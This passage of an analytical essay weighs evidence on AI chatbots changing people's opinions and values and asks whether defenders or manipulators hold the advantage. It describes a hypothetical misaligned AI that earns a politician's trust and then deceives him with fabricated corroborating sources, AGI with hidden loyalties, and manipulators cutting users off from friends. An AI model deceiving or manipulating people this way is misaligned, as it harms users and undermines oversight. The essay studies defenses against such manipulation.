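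People were also more careful about what they would repeat. They wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The share of participants who would publicly support a theory fell by 24 percentage points after an AI argued against it, and rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model, after an AI argued for it. If real posts follow the same pattern, false beliefs that AI spreads in private may reach other people less often than the changes in private belief suggest.

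### How long the effects last

AI's effect on policy opinions mostly fades within months. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of the original shift remained one month after the first of the 2025 experiments. In September 2026, 2,782 participants in the debating experiments answered another survey, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI did not give detectably more than the others.

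The experiments used different models and issues, but they suggest that most of the fading happens early and a small part of the effect lasts. The chatbots' effect on conspiracy beliefs seems to have held up better over the two months studied. This may be because someone who has learned why a piece of evidence is wrong has little reason to change her mind back, whereas she hears new arguments about politics every week.

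A person who talks to the same AI every evening would not have months to drift back to her earlier views. As a rough illustration, suppose that one conversation a month adds 13 points to someone's agreement with a position and that she keeps 40% of the accumulated shift until the next. The shift would level off at about 22 points just after each conversation and 9 points just before the next. The true figure could be lower if people tire of the same arguments, or higher if they come to trust the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research. *Risks from AI persuasion* had already pointed out that a persuader does not have to change someone permanently in one session if it can get her to come back before the effect wears off.

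### Months with a companion

Longer-running studies have mostly asked other questions. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people who already used AI companions chatted with a generic "Study Bot" once a week for a month and described how they saw the bot after each session. These chats were much less frequent than the woman's nightly conversations.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) comes closer to her situation. The researchers surveyed 1,182 active users of the companion app Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Of those 439, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. The study did not assign anyone to use a companion, so people whose social lives were already shrinking may have turned to the app more. It also lost nearly two-thirds of its participants, although the researchers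 corrected for this statistically.

The experiment measured well-being rather than values, but losing human contact matters for both. Someone who sees friends less often has fewer people to point out that they have changed, and hears fewer stories about outsiders from sources other than the chatbot.

Heavy use might also make people harder to persuade. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, frequent AI users were more resistant in both directions, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. People who use AI companions are likely to both use AI often and trust it, and the experiments do not show which tendency would be stronger over a year.

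### From opinions to values

People can change their opinions a lot without changing their values. The participants who gave more to Save the Children may have cared about children just as much before, and learned that their money would do more than they had thought. If so, the AI changed a belief, as the woman's chatbot would have done by telling her that the malaria charity's directors steal. The same could be true of most policy opinions. Someone who comes to support a new tax after reading twenty facts about hospitals may always have wanted good hospitals.

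Persuasion also worked differently in these experiments than it did with the companion chatbot. Presenting many facts worked best, and appealing to values worked less well. Human persuaders who said they had relied mostly on stories, their partner's values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on information. Values may be harder to change than opinions. Or ten minutes with a stranger may be too short for methods that depend on trust, and a policy rating may be the wrong measure of their effects.

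There is little evidence on whether AI can change people's values, and it is mixed. In the lottery experiment described earlier, a conversation with ChatGPT did not change how much people gave to the Against Malaria Foundation, but the conversation was not meant to change it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work by Landes, Francis and Everett in which AI advice changed people's moral stance. A change in moral stance is closer to a change in values, though it too can come from learning a new fact.

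These effect sizes also don't separate manipulation from rational persuasion. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, people and AI systems told to change someone's mind will probably use both rational and manipulative methods. Part of the 13-point shift in the debating experiments may therefore come from people responding properly to good arguments.

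The experimental conditions probably also made persuasion easier than usual. Researchers paid people to read and answer long political messages, which few would do unpaid, and people who sign up for such studies may be unusually open to the messages. No one argued the other side during the conversation. In ordinary life, a friend or relative might warn someone that the chatbot is biased, which could make it less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased.

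Other conditions made persuasion harder. Participants had never talked to the AI before and owed it no favors, and it had only one short conversation, without a voice or face, in which to persuade them. The results therefore cannot simply be treated as an upper limit on how persuasive an AI companion could be.

### Where Barnes's thresholds stand

None of this evidence meets Barnes's definition of highly competent persuasion. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as her definition requires, but in the US they moved by only a few points. The closest measure of trust comes from Costello and colleagues' first experiment, where people's trust in AI rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale after a conversation that promoted a conspiracy theory. That rise is worrying because the AI had misled them, but it falls far short of trusting the AI above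 other sources. But these experiments used only short text conversations, while Barnes imagined a charismatic avatar with fake videos and unlimited time.

The companion threshold is partly met. Developers can clearly control which side an AI argues for, and 331 of the 439 Character.AI users who answered the second survey were still using chatbots after about a year. But the threshold also requires the AI to influence the opinions of half its users as much as a partner would, and neither companion study measured that.

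The assistant threshold is probably the nearest. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and participants in the lottery experiment preferred the AI's advice to a human's. The debating experiments suggest that such users would often miss false claims. It is less clear whether half of them trust an assistant over their friends on questions they can't check, or let one product filter their news. The decision-makers Buterin describes consult several AI systems rather than relying on one.

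It is too early to score Barnes's probabilities, because they concern what $100 million of effort could achieve, and a demonstration that nobody has attempted may still be possible. She estimated that this sum would buy about 30 million practice conversations. In the 2025 experiments, the model that picked the most persuasive drafts learned from 56,283 conversations, which would cost less than $200,000 at her prices. A company with her budget could probably build something considerably more persuasive, and a popular companion app already collects conversations on a large scale from paying customers.

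## Whether persuasion favors attackers or defenders

The attack-defense balance is whether a given amount of effort achieves more when it goes into manipulating people or into protecting them. For example, a company that can buy millions of practice conversations to make a chatbot more persuasive could spend the same money on protecting people from it. If manipulation has a large advantage, even good laws and advisors will only delay it. In 2018 Wei Dai argued that manipulation has the advantage by default, at least when the target is people's values.

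### Dai's argument

Dai expected a world with many AI systems, some serving their owners and some serving nobody. Owners would have a strong incentive to use their AI to push other people's values in directions that suit them, even where the others lose more than the owners gain. He thought AI would help with this more than it helped to prevent it, for four reasons:

1. An attacker can measure success. It only has to check whether the target has accepted the new values, or has started doing things that benefit the attacker, and AI systems learn well when they have a clear result to train on.
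2. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful information and discussion, and it is unclear how anyone would teach an AI to do that.
3. A defender could avoid the problem by cutting off all outside contact. This would have to include other people, who may be repeating what somebody's AI told them, and it would badly damage the defender's own moral development.
4. People who are sure of simple values do not mind that cost, so they can block everything. People who are unsure what they value can't.

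If the maker of the woman's companion chatbot wanted its users to care less about foreigners, it could count cancelled donations every month and train the chatbot to increase that number. The maker of an advisor has no such number to train on, because it would have to know whether each cancellation came from manipulation, an honest argument or the need to support a sick mother.

Dai's examples of simple values include maximizing technological progress and glorifying a god. Someone with such values can tell an AI to block every message that might change those values. Dai cannot, because he thinks he still has moral learning to do. He expected this advantage to carry over into bargaining, because if AI systems settled their conflicts by merging, the terms would probably reflect how much power each side had beforehand.

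Dai's first premise has some experimental support, since Hackenburg and colleagues used people's ratings after conversations to train a model that picks more persuasive messages. But Barnes points out in *Risks from AI persuasion* that the easiest thing to measure is what people say immediately afterwards, which may differ from what they believe and may not last. To learn whether a message changed how someone acts, an attacker needs follow-up surveys or long records of behavior. Barnes expects such data to become easier to collect once people talk to AI personas regularly. The premise therefore fits a company that offers AI companions better than an anonymous propagandist.

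Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) give a more general reason to expect attackers to do well in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*. Exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less planning and coordination than defending everything, and defenders also have to keep adapting. The gap widens as the number of places to attack grows. But Corsi and colleagues add that AI itself favors neither side. The same system can help attackers in one field and defenders in another, depending on who has access to it, how easily people can modify it and what safeguards are in place.

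### Objections and Christiano's replies

Dai compared human values to a machine-learning system that fails on adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to make it go wrong. He suspected that people's judgments about values make sense only in a small range of situations. An AI safety researcher who replied thought the comparison weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly as well as react, and explicit reasoning has worked in environments very unlike those where humans evolved. Dai agreed that reasoning and intuitive reactions can check each other, and that this often protects people from human manipulators. But he said both can fail in the same direction, as when someone reasons toward what she already wants to believe. He counted Nazism and cults among the cases where human manipulators had succeeded, and doubted that the check would protect people from much stronger ones.

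Another commenter argued that either people can't recognize the situations in which their values go wrong, so nobody can solve the problem, or they can, so they are immune. This leaves out the most common case, in which someone recognizes a mistake later, after rest, time and help from other people. For example, a woman may realize in March that a chatbot fooled her in December. Her chance of realizing it depends largely on whether she still has time and friends who can help.

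The researcher also doubted that the danger was very large. He put the chance that AI persuasion causes an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000, a hundredth of his figure for misaligned AI, though he called these numbers very fake. For persuasion to cause a catastrophe, people must use AI to persuade, AI must be better at persuading than at defending (or people must decline the defense), and the result must be bad enough. Dai thought misalignment was at most five times as risky as persuasion. The researcher's ratio was much larger mostly because of two other considerations, which he thought did not apply to misaligned AI. First, he expected to find many more risks about as plausible as persuasion, and they could not all be likely to cause the catastrophe. Second, he thought a society that coordinated badly enough to be ruined by persuasion would probably have other problems just as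 serious, so solving persuasion alone would not save it.

Paul Christiano agreed with Dai in the 2018 discussion that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating values. In their later exchange about filters, he used a simple model to support his view that an equally capable defender could usually recognize a manipulative message:

- *X* is the view he would reach after ideal deliberation.
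- *X′* is the view he actually reaches.
- *X″* is his AI's best guess about *X*, which guides what the AI does for him.

An attacker sends a message to shift *X′*, hoping that *X″* will follow. If the AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker will fail, because the AI can also predict the shift and discount it. Suppose the woman rates her concern for strangers at 70 in January and 40 in December. If her AI knows that a year of such stories lowers anyone's rating by 30, regardless of how much concern strangers deserve, it should keep its estimate at 70.

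The model protects what the AI does with the woman's money, but not her own thinking. She would tell her AI that strangers are not her concern, and it would keep acting as if they were. An AI that overrides its user in this way has taken over her decisions. Christiano listed three complications: nobody has a definition of ideal deliberation, a real AI would probably defer to its user in some way other than treating her opinions as evidence, and an attacker may know things about other people that the defender does not. The last is a serious problem with companion apps, because the company can compare millions of users and an advisor may see only one.

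Christiano thought that even if an attacker sent only the most persuasive of several drafts, a defender could eventually notice the errors pushing toward the same conclusion. If honest replies favored that conclusion half the time, ten in a row would favor it by chance about once in 1,000 tries. But to use this test, the defender has to know how often honest replies should favor the conclusion, and people in a moral dispute disagree about that.

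### Judging influence without knowing the right answer

Dai's second premise matters most, because a defender that could measure manipulation could train on that measurement, just as an attacker trains on success. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* warns that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, and gives selective use of facts as an example.

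Defenders can test how well they detect manipulation in factual disputes by using statements already known to be true or false. In a secure setting, they could train one AI to convince people of these statements by any trick that works, then train a second AI to spot the tricks that made people believe the false ones. Some of what the second AI learned, such as how to recognize flattery, would probably carry over to arguments about values. But nobody has a list of moral questions with known answers to test it on, and if moral anti-realism is true, no such list could be independent of what people value.

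A defender might not need such a list. People could judge influence by its process, just as they judge whether a trial was fair without knowing whether the defendant is guilty. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses as its standard the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. They then discuss the issue in small groups with people who may disagree, question competing experts, and answer the survey again. If talking to an AI moves people's opinions in the same directions as this process does, that is some reason to think its influence is healthy.

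Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, which had 2,460 participants. The proposals covered taxes, benefits, energy, voting and how chatbots should behave. The researchers then had 4,088 other Americans each talk to one of six AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, without telling the models to persuade anyone. Three-quarters of these participants discussed one of the poll topics, and the rest talked about travel.

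About 44% of those who discussed a policy topic said the conversation had changed their views. On average, individual answers moved by 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for the general policy questions and by 1.30 for the chatbot questions. Across proposals, opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls. This association was statistically significant for both sets of questions, but it did not appear among the people who talked about travel. The six models had similar effects on opinion even though participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others, so a user's impression of a chatbot is a poor guide to how it is influencing her.

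The polls narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the AI conversations left it about the same. Opinions became slightly more spread out after the AI conversations, though the difference from the travel group was not significant. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more sycophantic than a stranger from the other party, but they did not test this explanation.

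In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt say the standard assumes that people in deliberative polls change their minds mainly because of good influences, such as new information and reflection. They also have to assume that a different random sample would have moved in roughly the same way. Neither assumption is certain. Experts choose what goes into the briefing materials, and quieter participants may follow confident ones. Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that the idea that this kind of discussion is the right standard comes from Western liberal democracies.

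The benchmark can also miss manipulation, because an AI could move people in the same direction as a poll with bad arguments or half the evidence. Kroner Dale and colleagues therefore want developers to use the benchmark alongside other tests and not to train models to match it. A model trained to match it might learn to push users toward the poll results by whatever means worked. A mismatch with the poll doesn't prove manipulation either, because an AI may use important information that the briefing materials left out.

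The proposals were about policy, so the results are weak evidence of what people care about. But organizers could hold a deliberative poll on how much a town owes to strangers. If concern for strangers held steady among people who deliberated and fell among people who used a particular companion app, regulators would have a reason to examine the app. The standard would also allow values to change, because each new poll could come out differently. Its weakness is that the people who deliberate come from the same population as the app's users. If the app had already changed the values of half the town, many participants would start with those changed values.

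### Technique, endorsement and comparison

A defender can combine this comparison with the two other tests that have come up so far.

| Test | What the defender checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Whether the influence relied on methods such as covert conditioning or one-sided selection | Honest people use some of the same methods, and attackers invent new ones |
| Reflective endorsement | Whether the person approves of the change after informed and unpressured thought | Manipulation may have changed the standards by which she approves |
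| Comparison with deliberation | Whether opinion moved as it does among people who deliberate under fair conditions | It works on group averages and needs recent, trustworthy polls |

The technique test does not depend on the woman's present values, so an attacker can't defeat it by changing them. That makes it the best of the three tests for rules that apply to companies. It is weaker for judging her case, because finding that someone used a bad technique does not show that it changed her values. She might have reached the same view honestly.

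Reflective endorsement is attractive mainly because it leaves the verdict to her. Asking her in advance would partly remedy its weakness. In January, someone could describe the chatbot's methods to her without saying which way they would push her, and ask whether she would accept a change produced by those methods. Her answer would depend on her January standards rather than on values she acquired later, but she may have good reasons to revise those standards too.

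The AI safety researcher who debated Dai suggested another check. Before showing a user a persuasive letter, her AI could tell her that a different letter would have convinced her of the opposite, and ask whether she still wanted to read this one. If either letter would have convinced her, being convinced by one is little evidence that it is right. Dai replied that people can fall for bad counterarguments too, so the AI would have to attach this warning to almost everything. Reading the counterarguments would not be safe, since the user's own AI would have optimized them, and friends might stop sending her their ideas for fear of what her AI would do in reply. The warning may be more useful after she has been persuaded, as a reason to treat her new belief as tentative for a while.

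None of the three tests gives a defender a measure as clear as a count of cancelled donations. Dai's second premise is therefore right about how hard the defender's task is, but a combination of imperfect tests can still guide training and enforcement. An influence would be suspect on all three tests if it used covert methods, moved people away from the views deliberators moved toward, and left people unwilling to examine how their views changed.

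### The defenders' case

Defenders have some advantages that Dai's argument leaves out. One is that people are wary by nature, as Barnes argues on evolutionary grounds. She notes that MKUltra, a secret CIA program that looked for extreme methods of control, had little success, though her impression is that it was not well run. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes a fuller case in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that most propaganda fails because people check a message against what they already believe and judge whether its source is competent and well-meaning.

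Maynard (2026) starts from the theory of epistemic vigilance, which Dan Sperber developed with Mercier and others, but reaches a more worrying conclusion. He proposes that the process that makes chatbots useful may also give them characteristics that evade people's vigilance, even when the chatbots are accurate and nobody intends to deceive. This is a hypothesis, but a plausible one. People look for signs of ignorance, impatience or self-interest in a speaker, and a fluent, tireless chatbot that asks for nothing shows very few. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* is closer to Mercier about the present. It judges extreme persuasion of individuals unlikely to be a serious threat for now, and doubts that a hostile AI could rely on it. But it calls for more research on companions and dependency, where people's wariness has the most time to fade.

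A second advantage belongs to whoever is telling the truth. Scott Alexander, in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), calls violence a symmetric weapon because it works equally well for good and bad people. Storytelling is also symmetric. A moving film about a smoker with lung cancer will persuade people, but so will one about a man with cancer from asbestos whose life was saved by research a tobacco company funded. Logical debate is an asymmetric weapon because, under good conditions, the side that is right can present stronger evidence. The conspiracy experiments gave this some support, since requiring the AI to use only accurate arguments weakened it much more when it promoted the theories than when it argued against them.

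Alexander's conditions are demanding, since two people who disagree must both choose to talk, respect each other, accept that they could be wrong, stay on the subject and have no audience to impress. Even then, minds change slowly and only partly, a process he compares to months of psychotherapy. A companion chatbot seems to meet several of these conditions because it is private, polite and patient. But it fails the one that matters most here, accepting that it could be wrong, because nothing the woman says can change the conclusion its training favors. Carefully selected facts can also help the wrong side. Alexander mentions that tobacco companies paid for accurate research into other causes of disease to draw attention away from smoking.

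Trust that builds up over time should also help defenders, because a source that lies will eventually get caught while an honest one builds a good record. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) argues that a good record can also make a user easier to deceive. In its example, an AI gives a politician excellent advice for months. He ignores one of its warnings about infrastructure, and his state has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the AI tells him, falsely, that a longtime advisor is secretly undermining him. A think-tank report, emails from constituents and a remark by his chief of staff all seem to confirm it, but all three trace back to the AI. The false claim looks like the many surprising claims that turned out to be true, so he never thinks to check it.

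The example assumes AI far more capable than today's and an absence of safeguards, but its main point applies more widely. The more useful an AI is, the more a person loses by distrusting it. A politician who checked every claim would work more slowly than rivals who did not. A second AI could expose the first if it were willing and in a position to do so, but both conditions depend on whether loyal AI will exist, which is disputed. Even then, he might respond by trusting one AI more, trusting both less, or treating the disagreement as an ordinary mistake.

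The last advantage is that people can decline to listen. They don't have to judge which messages are manipulative, and declining works against an attacker of any ability as long as the attacker's messages don't reach them. The woman can delete the app, but she can't so easily avoid neighbors, colleagues and news sites that use the same AI. If she tries, she loses what she could have learned from them.

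### Which advantages survive when the dispute is about values

If moral anti-realism is true, the advantage of truth weakens more than the others when people argue about values. On a basic question, such as how much strangers matter, no moral fact gives the honest side better evidence. Truth still helps with factual questions that bear on people's values, such as whether malaria nets save lives, and an honest opponent can still show someone that two of her values conflict. But once two people agree on the facts and each has consistent values, debate no longer tends to favor either of them.

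One commenter asked Dai how a person's values could be wrong if those values are the standard. Dai had no definite answer, but he thought that some values are less arbitrary than others. He contrasted values that someone learned in childhood, or could justify by deep philosophical argument, with values caused by a cosmic ray hitting her brain. A value that a person holds because a chatbot was warmer on some evenings than on others looks more like the cosmic ray case. An anti-realist can therefore object to the chatbot without claiming that strangers objectively matter. Dai's appeal to childhood learning is less attractive, since people also learn prejudices as children.

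Wariness works better here, because people can judge a speaker's motives without knowing any moral facts. But people are probably most wary of requests that would leave them worse off, and the woman's new values save her money. Trust is less reliable, because users can check an AI's record on train times and tax rules but have no similar record of its moral advice. They may trust that advice just because the AI has been right about facts.

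Refusing to listen still works fully as a defense, but it brings back Dai's fourth premise. Everyone loses a great deal by it except people who are sure they have nothing left to learn, who lose nothing. The AI safety researcher doubted that many people would use AI to make their values permanent, because groups change what they reward, so someone who wants status has a reason to stay flexible. Dai thought that few people plan so far ahead. He expected them to see others gain status by using AI to prove their loyalty, copy them, and go a little further each time. If he is right, refusing to listen, the defense that depends least on moral truth, is also the most likely to stop honest changes of mind.

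### Three illustrations

The following numbers are invented to illustrate how much the balance between attackers and defenders depends on what happens after a defense fails, and therefore how much an attacker gains by interfering with recovery.

Repetition helps attackers. If an advisor has a 99% chance of stopping each manipulative attempt, independently of the others, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). At one attempt a night, 200 attempts would take less than seven months.

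One success may not matter much if something undoes it. Suppose that friends and second thoughts reverse nine successes in ten. Then only one attempt in 1,000 does lasting damage, and the chance of any lasting damage in 200 attempts falls to about 18%. An attacker who understood this would try to stop the woman from confiding in her friends. If every successful message also persuaded her to do that, nothing would reverse it and the chance would return to 87%.

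Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who finds a fixed blind spot in the advisor can exploit it every night, but if this attacker can't exploit any of the advisor's weaknesses, 200 attempts will achieve no more than one attempt would.

**Illustration 2: filtering.** Of 1,000 messages, 10 are manipulative. A filter blocks 95% of these and 5% of the honest ones. On average it blocks 9.5 manipulative messages and 49.5 honest ones, so about 84% of the blocked messages are honest. This share is high because nearly all messages are honest. With the same error rates, if 200 of the 1,000 were manipulative, only about 17% of the blocked messages would be honest.

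Suppose that 20 of the honest messages are warnings about the companion app from people who know the woman. The filter would normally block one of them. An attacker could send crude manipulative messages that copy the style of these warnings, so that the filter learns to flag that style and blocks ten. The honest share of blocked messages would rise only from 84% to 86%, so an auditor watching that figure would be unlikely to notice that half the warnings were being blocked. The attacker could also send harmless messages that look suspicious until she loses patience with the filter and switches it off. If she receives 1,000 messages a month, all ten manipulative ones would then reach her each month, instead of about one every two months.

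**Illustration 3: recovery.** Each month, manipulation captures 2% of the people who are not captured, and 8% of captured people recover. The captured share stops growing when the two flows are equal. If *c* is that share, 0.02 × (1 − *c*) = 0.08 × *c*, so *c* is 20%. If the share starts at zero, it reaches about 14% after a year.

| Captured each month | Recovering each month | Long-run captured share |
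|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 20% |
| 4% | 8% | 33% |
| 2% | 4% | 33% |
| 2% | 1% | 67% |
| 2% | 0% | 100% |
| 2% | 16% | 11% |

The long-run share of people captured depends only on the ratio of the capture rate to the recovery rate, so an attacker gains as much by halving the recovery rate as by doubling the capture rate. Halving the recovery rate, by turning people against their old friends, may be easier than becoming twice as persuasive.

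The table may also be too optimistic, because people often recover by talking to someone who is still unaffected. Suppose the recovery rate is 8% multiplied by the unaffected share of the population. The captured share then settles at 25% instead of 20%. If an attacker cuts the 8% to 2%, the simpler calculation gives a captured share of 50%. But when recovery depends on unaffected people, manipulation eventually captures everyone, because fewer and fewer people are left to help.

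By the same arithmetic, defenders gain as much in the long run from doubling the recovery rate as from halving the capture rate. Helping people recover also avoids part of Dai's second premise. A defender has to identify manipulation to block it, but can help people recover by offering everyone the same things, such as time away from the app, a record of how their views have changed, and contact with people outside their circle. Someone who changed her mind for good reasons can accept all of these and keep her new view.

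### When each side has the advantage

The balance depends partly on who has the stronger AI. By Christiano's argument, a defender's AI has a reasonable chance of recognizing most manipulation if it is about as capable as the attacker's and has similar information. An ordinary company selling AI companions probably won't have better models than the leading laboratories, so users with a loyal AI advisor could have the stronger AI. They would not have this advantage if the manipulator were the most capable AI in existence, or if it alone had data on millions of other users.

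Longer exposure helps the attacker. Over a year, a companion can try every night, learn from each reply, and earn trust on small matters before trying to influence large ones. A stranger who has only ten minutes must overcome people's natural wariness, and most of the change he achieves will fade.

Defenders are also much better placed when the dispute is about facts than when it is about values. They can check factual claims against evidence, train their systems on known answers and correct people afterwards. In disputes about values, they have to test how the persuasion was done, and these tests are better at catching covert methods than at catching a one-sided selection of true stories. But many attacks on values rely on factual claims, and defenders keep their advantage against those claims.

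Reversibility probably matters most. If people can return to their earlier values, or go on to better ones, defenders can tolerate frequent failures. If a decision is final, such as signing away all of one's savings or giving an AI permanent instructions, the attacker needs to succeed only once, and the 87% in the first illustration is the relevant figure. A defender with limited resources should therefore protect these decisions first, for example with a mandatory delay and a review by someone the attacker has not been talking to.

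## Whether the defenses remove the case for lock-in

The argument for fixing values early depends on the premise that nothing short of lock-in will protect them. Every defense has gaps, so the premise is true if "protect" means complete protection. But lock-in can also go wrong, and even if it succeeds, people lose whatever they would have learned by continuing to think. The argument therefore fails if the defenses leave a smaller expected loss than lock-in would.

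### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a future in which people reflect well and act on their conclusions is worth 1. A future with present values fixed forever is worth 0.7, because those values are decent but contain mistakes that nobody can correct any more. A future with manipulated values that last is worth 0.1. If values stay open and the chance of lasting manipulation is *p*, the future is worth on average:

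*(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0.1 = 1 − 0.9p*

A flawless lock-in guarantees 0.7, so it is the better choice only if *p* is above one third.

But lock-in could go wrong if someone captured the process and locked in their own values, or if engineers made a mistake. If there is a 20% chance of this, and the result is also worth 0.1, lock-in is worth 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. Lock-in is then the better choice only if *p* is above about 47%.

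The table gives this threshold for other assumptions.

| Worth of present values, fixed forever | Flawless lock-in | 20% chance of capture or failure | 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 64% | 73% |
| 0.7 | 33% | 47% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 29% | 47% |

On the middle row, mediocre defenses could be enough. If the chance of lasting manipulation were 60% without them, cutting it by a quarter would be more than enough to bring it below 47%. If it were 90%, they would have to cut it by about half. Some warnings and wardens have halved an AI's influence in a single session, but nobody knows how much this would lower the chance that manipulated values last.

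The defenses also have drawbacks. If filters and delays kept out some good arguments, so that reflection was worth only 0.95, the 47% threshold would fall to about 44%.

The result depends more on how good present values are. Someone who scores them at 0.9 should accept lock-in even when the risk of manipulation is much lower. But people in most past centuries, including many who saw nothing wrong with slavery, would probably have scored their own values highly, so a high score is weak evidence that those values are good.

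The two risks are also linked, because AI that can manipulate a whole society can probably manipulate the people who write its permanent constitution. If capture or failure were as likely as lasting manipulation, lock-in would never be the better choice on the middle row. If it were half as likely, lock-in would be better only if *p* were above 50%. The case for lock-in therefore requires a process much safer than the society around it.

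### Anti-realists who see no gain in reflection

Some anti-realists judge the future by what they care about now and see nothing to gain from further reflection. For them, an open future without manipulation is worth the same 0.7 as a successful lock-in, so they only have to compare the risks. If lock-in has a 20% chance of failing, they should prefer it whenever the chance of lasting manipulation is above 20%, so the defenses have to be much better to persuade them.

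Others go further and count honest change as a loss. If an open future without manipulation were worth only 0.5 to them, they should prefer lock-in however good the defenses were, unless lock-in had more than a one-in-three chance of failing. The defenses cannot satisfy them, because the defenses are meant to allow the changes these people want to prevent.

An anti-realist who doesn't want new values may still gain from reflection. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that under fairly broad conditions people should expect to do better if they refine their values before acting on them. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and at first they see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. After some thought or conversation, they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so they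 can divide it in a way that suits both.

The gain comes from being able to choose between more specific options. Suppose the woman with the companion chatbot values "helping strangers" at 5 without having thought about how to do it. Closer thought reveals two equally likely forms of help, one worth 7 to her and the other worth 3. The average is still 5, but she can now choose the one worth 7. London and Mohseni also show that refinement can be expected to leave both sides of a bargain better off, so two countries that locked in vague values might miss deals that both would want.

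The theorem supports only part of the case for openness. It covers refinements that make people's existing commitments more precise, which London and Mohseni distinguish from experiences that transform what someone wants. It also assumes that people do not expect further thought to change, on average, how much they value an option. A woman who expects a chatbot to weaken her concern for strangers violates that assumption. Still, if refinement made an open future worth 0.75 instead of 0.7, the anti-realist's threshold would rise from 20% to about 26%.

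### Whether lock-in escapes the problem

Lock-in can protect present values only if people have an AI they can trust, agree on a statement of their values, and lock those values in while nobody is manipulating them. The defenses have much the same requirements, since someone has to build a loyal advisor, decide what counts as manipulation, and set up the protections before most people lose interest in them.

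Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) warns that AI systems could have secret loyalties that nobody can detect. An AGI that had such a loyalty and enforced a constitution could rule permanently, while a disloyal advisor could mislead its users only until someone replaced it. Reloading the AGI's stored original would not expose the loyalty, because the original would have it too.

Capture might not require any secrecy. Forethought expects that, by default, the governing board of a project that builds superintelligence would make the final decision whenever the AI's constitution was unclear or needed changing. The board could then decide many questions that the public thought were already settled. If one person took control, the result could be worse. In its essay on path-dependence, Forethought suggests that people likely to become dictators are more narcissistic and psychopathic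 than average, and notes that a dictator never has to listen to an opposing argument.

It would also be hard to agree on what to lock in. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that no consistent formal statement can represent human values completely, because those values are plural. Since every government and moral framework relies on some statement of its values, the paper says the mistake is closing the statement to revision. An unchangeable constitution would be closed in this way. Advocates of lock-in could add a procedure for revising it, but the AGI would then have to tell honest revisions from manipulated ones, which is the task that makes defense difficult.

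A vote would not solve this. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, an essay on how a small group should use the power to steer the future, dismisses as unrealistic an immediate, binding vote by all of humanity on every aspect of the future. Such a vote would also be an exceptional target for manipulation, because the losers would have no later election in which to try again.

Timing is also a problem for lock-in. Permanent enforcement requires AGI, but a good companion app may be able to change what a lonely person values in several months. People would probably choose which values to lock in after years of talking to persuasive AI. Until AGI exists, advocates of lock-in have only laws and constitutions, which the public can repeal. Even they therefore have a reason to build the defenses first. *Risks from AI persuasion* adds that protecting people from manipulative systems very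 probably requires progress on alignment, and so does lock-in.

The advocate's strongest answer is that lock-in needs all this only once, while the defenses have to keep working. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an AGI's goals could stay the same for an extremely long time, because computers can compare copies of their data and repair any that have changed. In a Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill adds that many of the forces that overturned past regimes could disappear. Rulers might no longer die of old age, and few new technologies would upset the existing order once people had invented nearly everything. If one power dominated the world, it would have no foreign rivals.

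A small annual risk can add up to a large one. Suppose the defenses have a 1% chance each year of letting through some manipulation that becomes permanent. The total chance passes the 47% threshold after 63 years. But if the annual chance starts at 1% and falls by 3% of its value each year, the total never rises above about 28%. Defenders therefore need to keep reducing the risk as attackers improve, but they don't need to eliminate it. They may not need to do this forever either, because after a century of protected reflection, people might choose to fix some values with much better reason than they have today.

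Leaving values open can still be risky, however. Manipulated values used to last only so long, because the people who held them died and their children often disagreed. MacAskill describes several ways this limit could disappear without anyone setting up a constitution. Parents might choose their children's preferences, people might edit their own, and the first groups to settle other star systems might hold those systems indefinitely. If a companion app had made half a population indifferent to strangers just before such technologies arrived, that indifference could last.

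Overall, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. If he is right, events this century will matter a great deal, but most of the uncertainty will remain afterwards. That would weaken the claim that anyone who fails to lock in values soon will lose the chance to influence them.

### How the defenses combine

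The defenses cover some of each other's gaps. Advisors can catch some of the manipulation that foreign attackers send despite legal limits, and friends and time away can help people recover from what the advisors miss.

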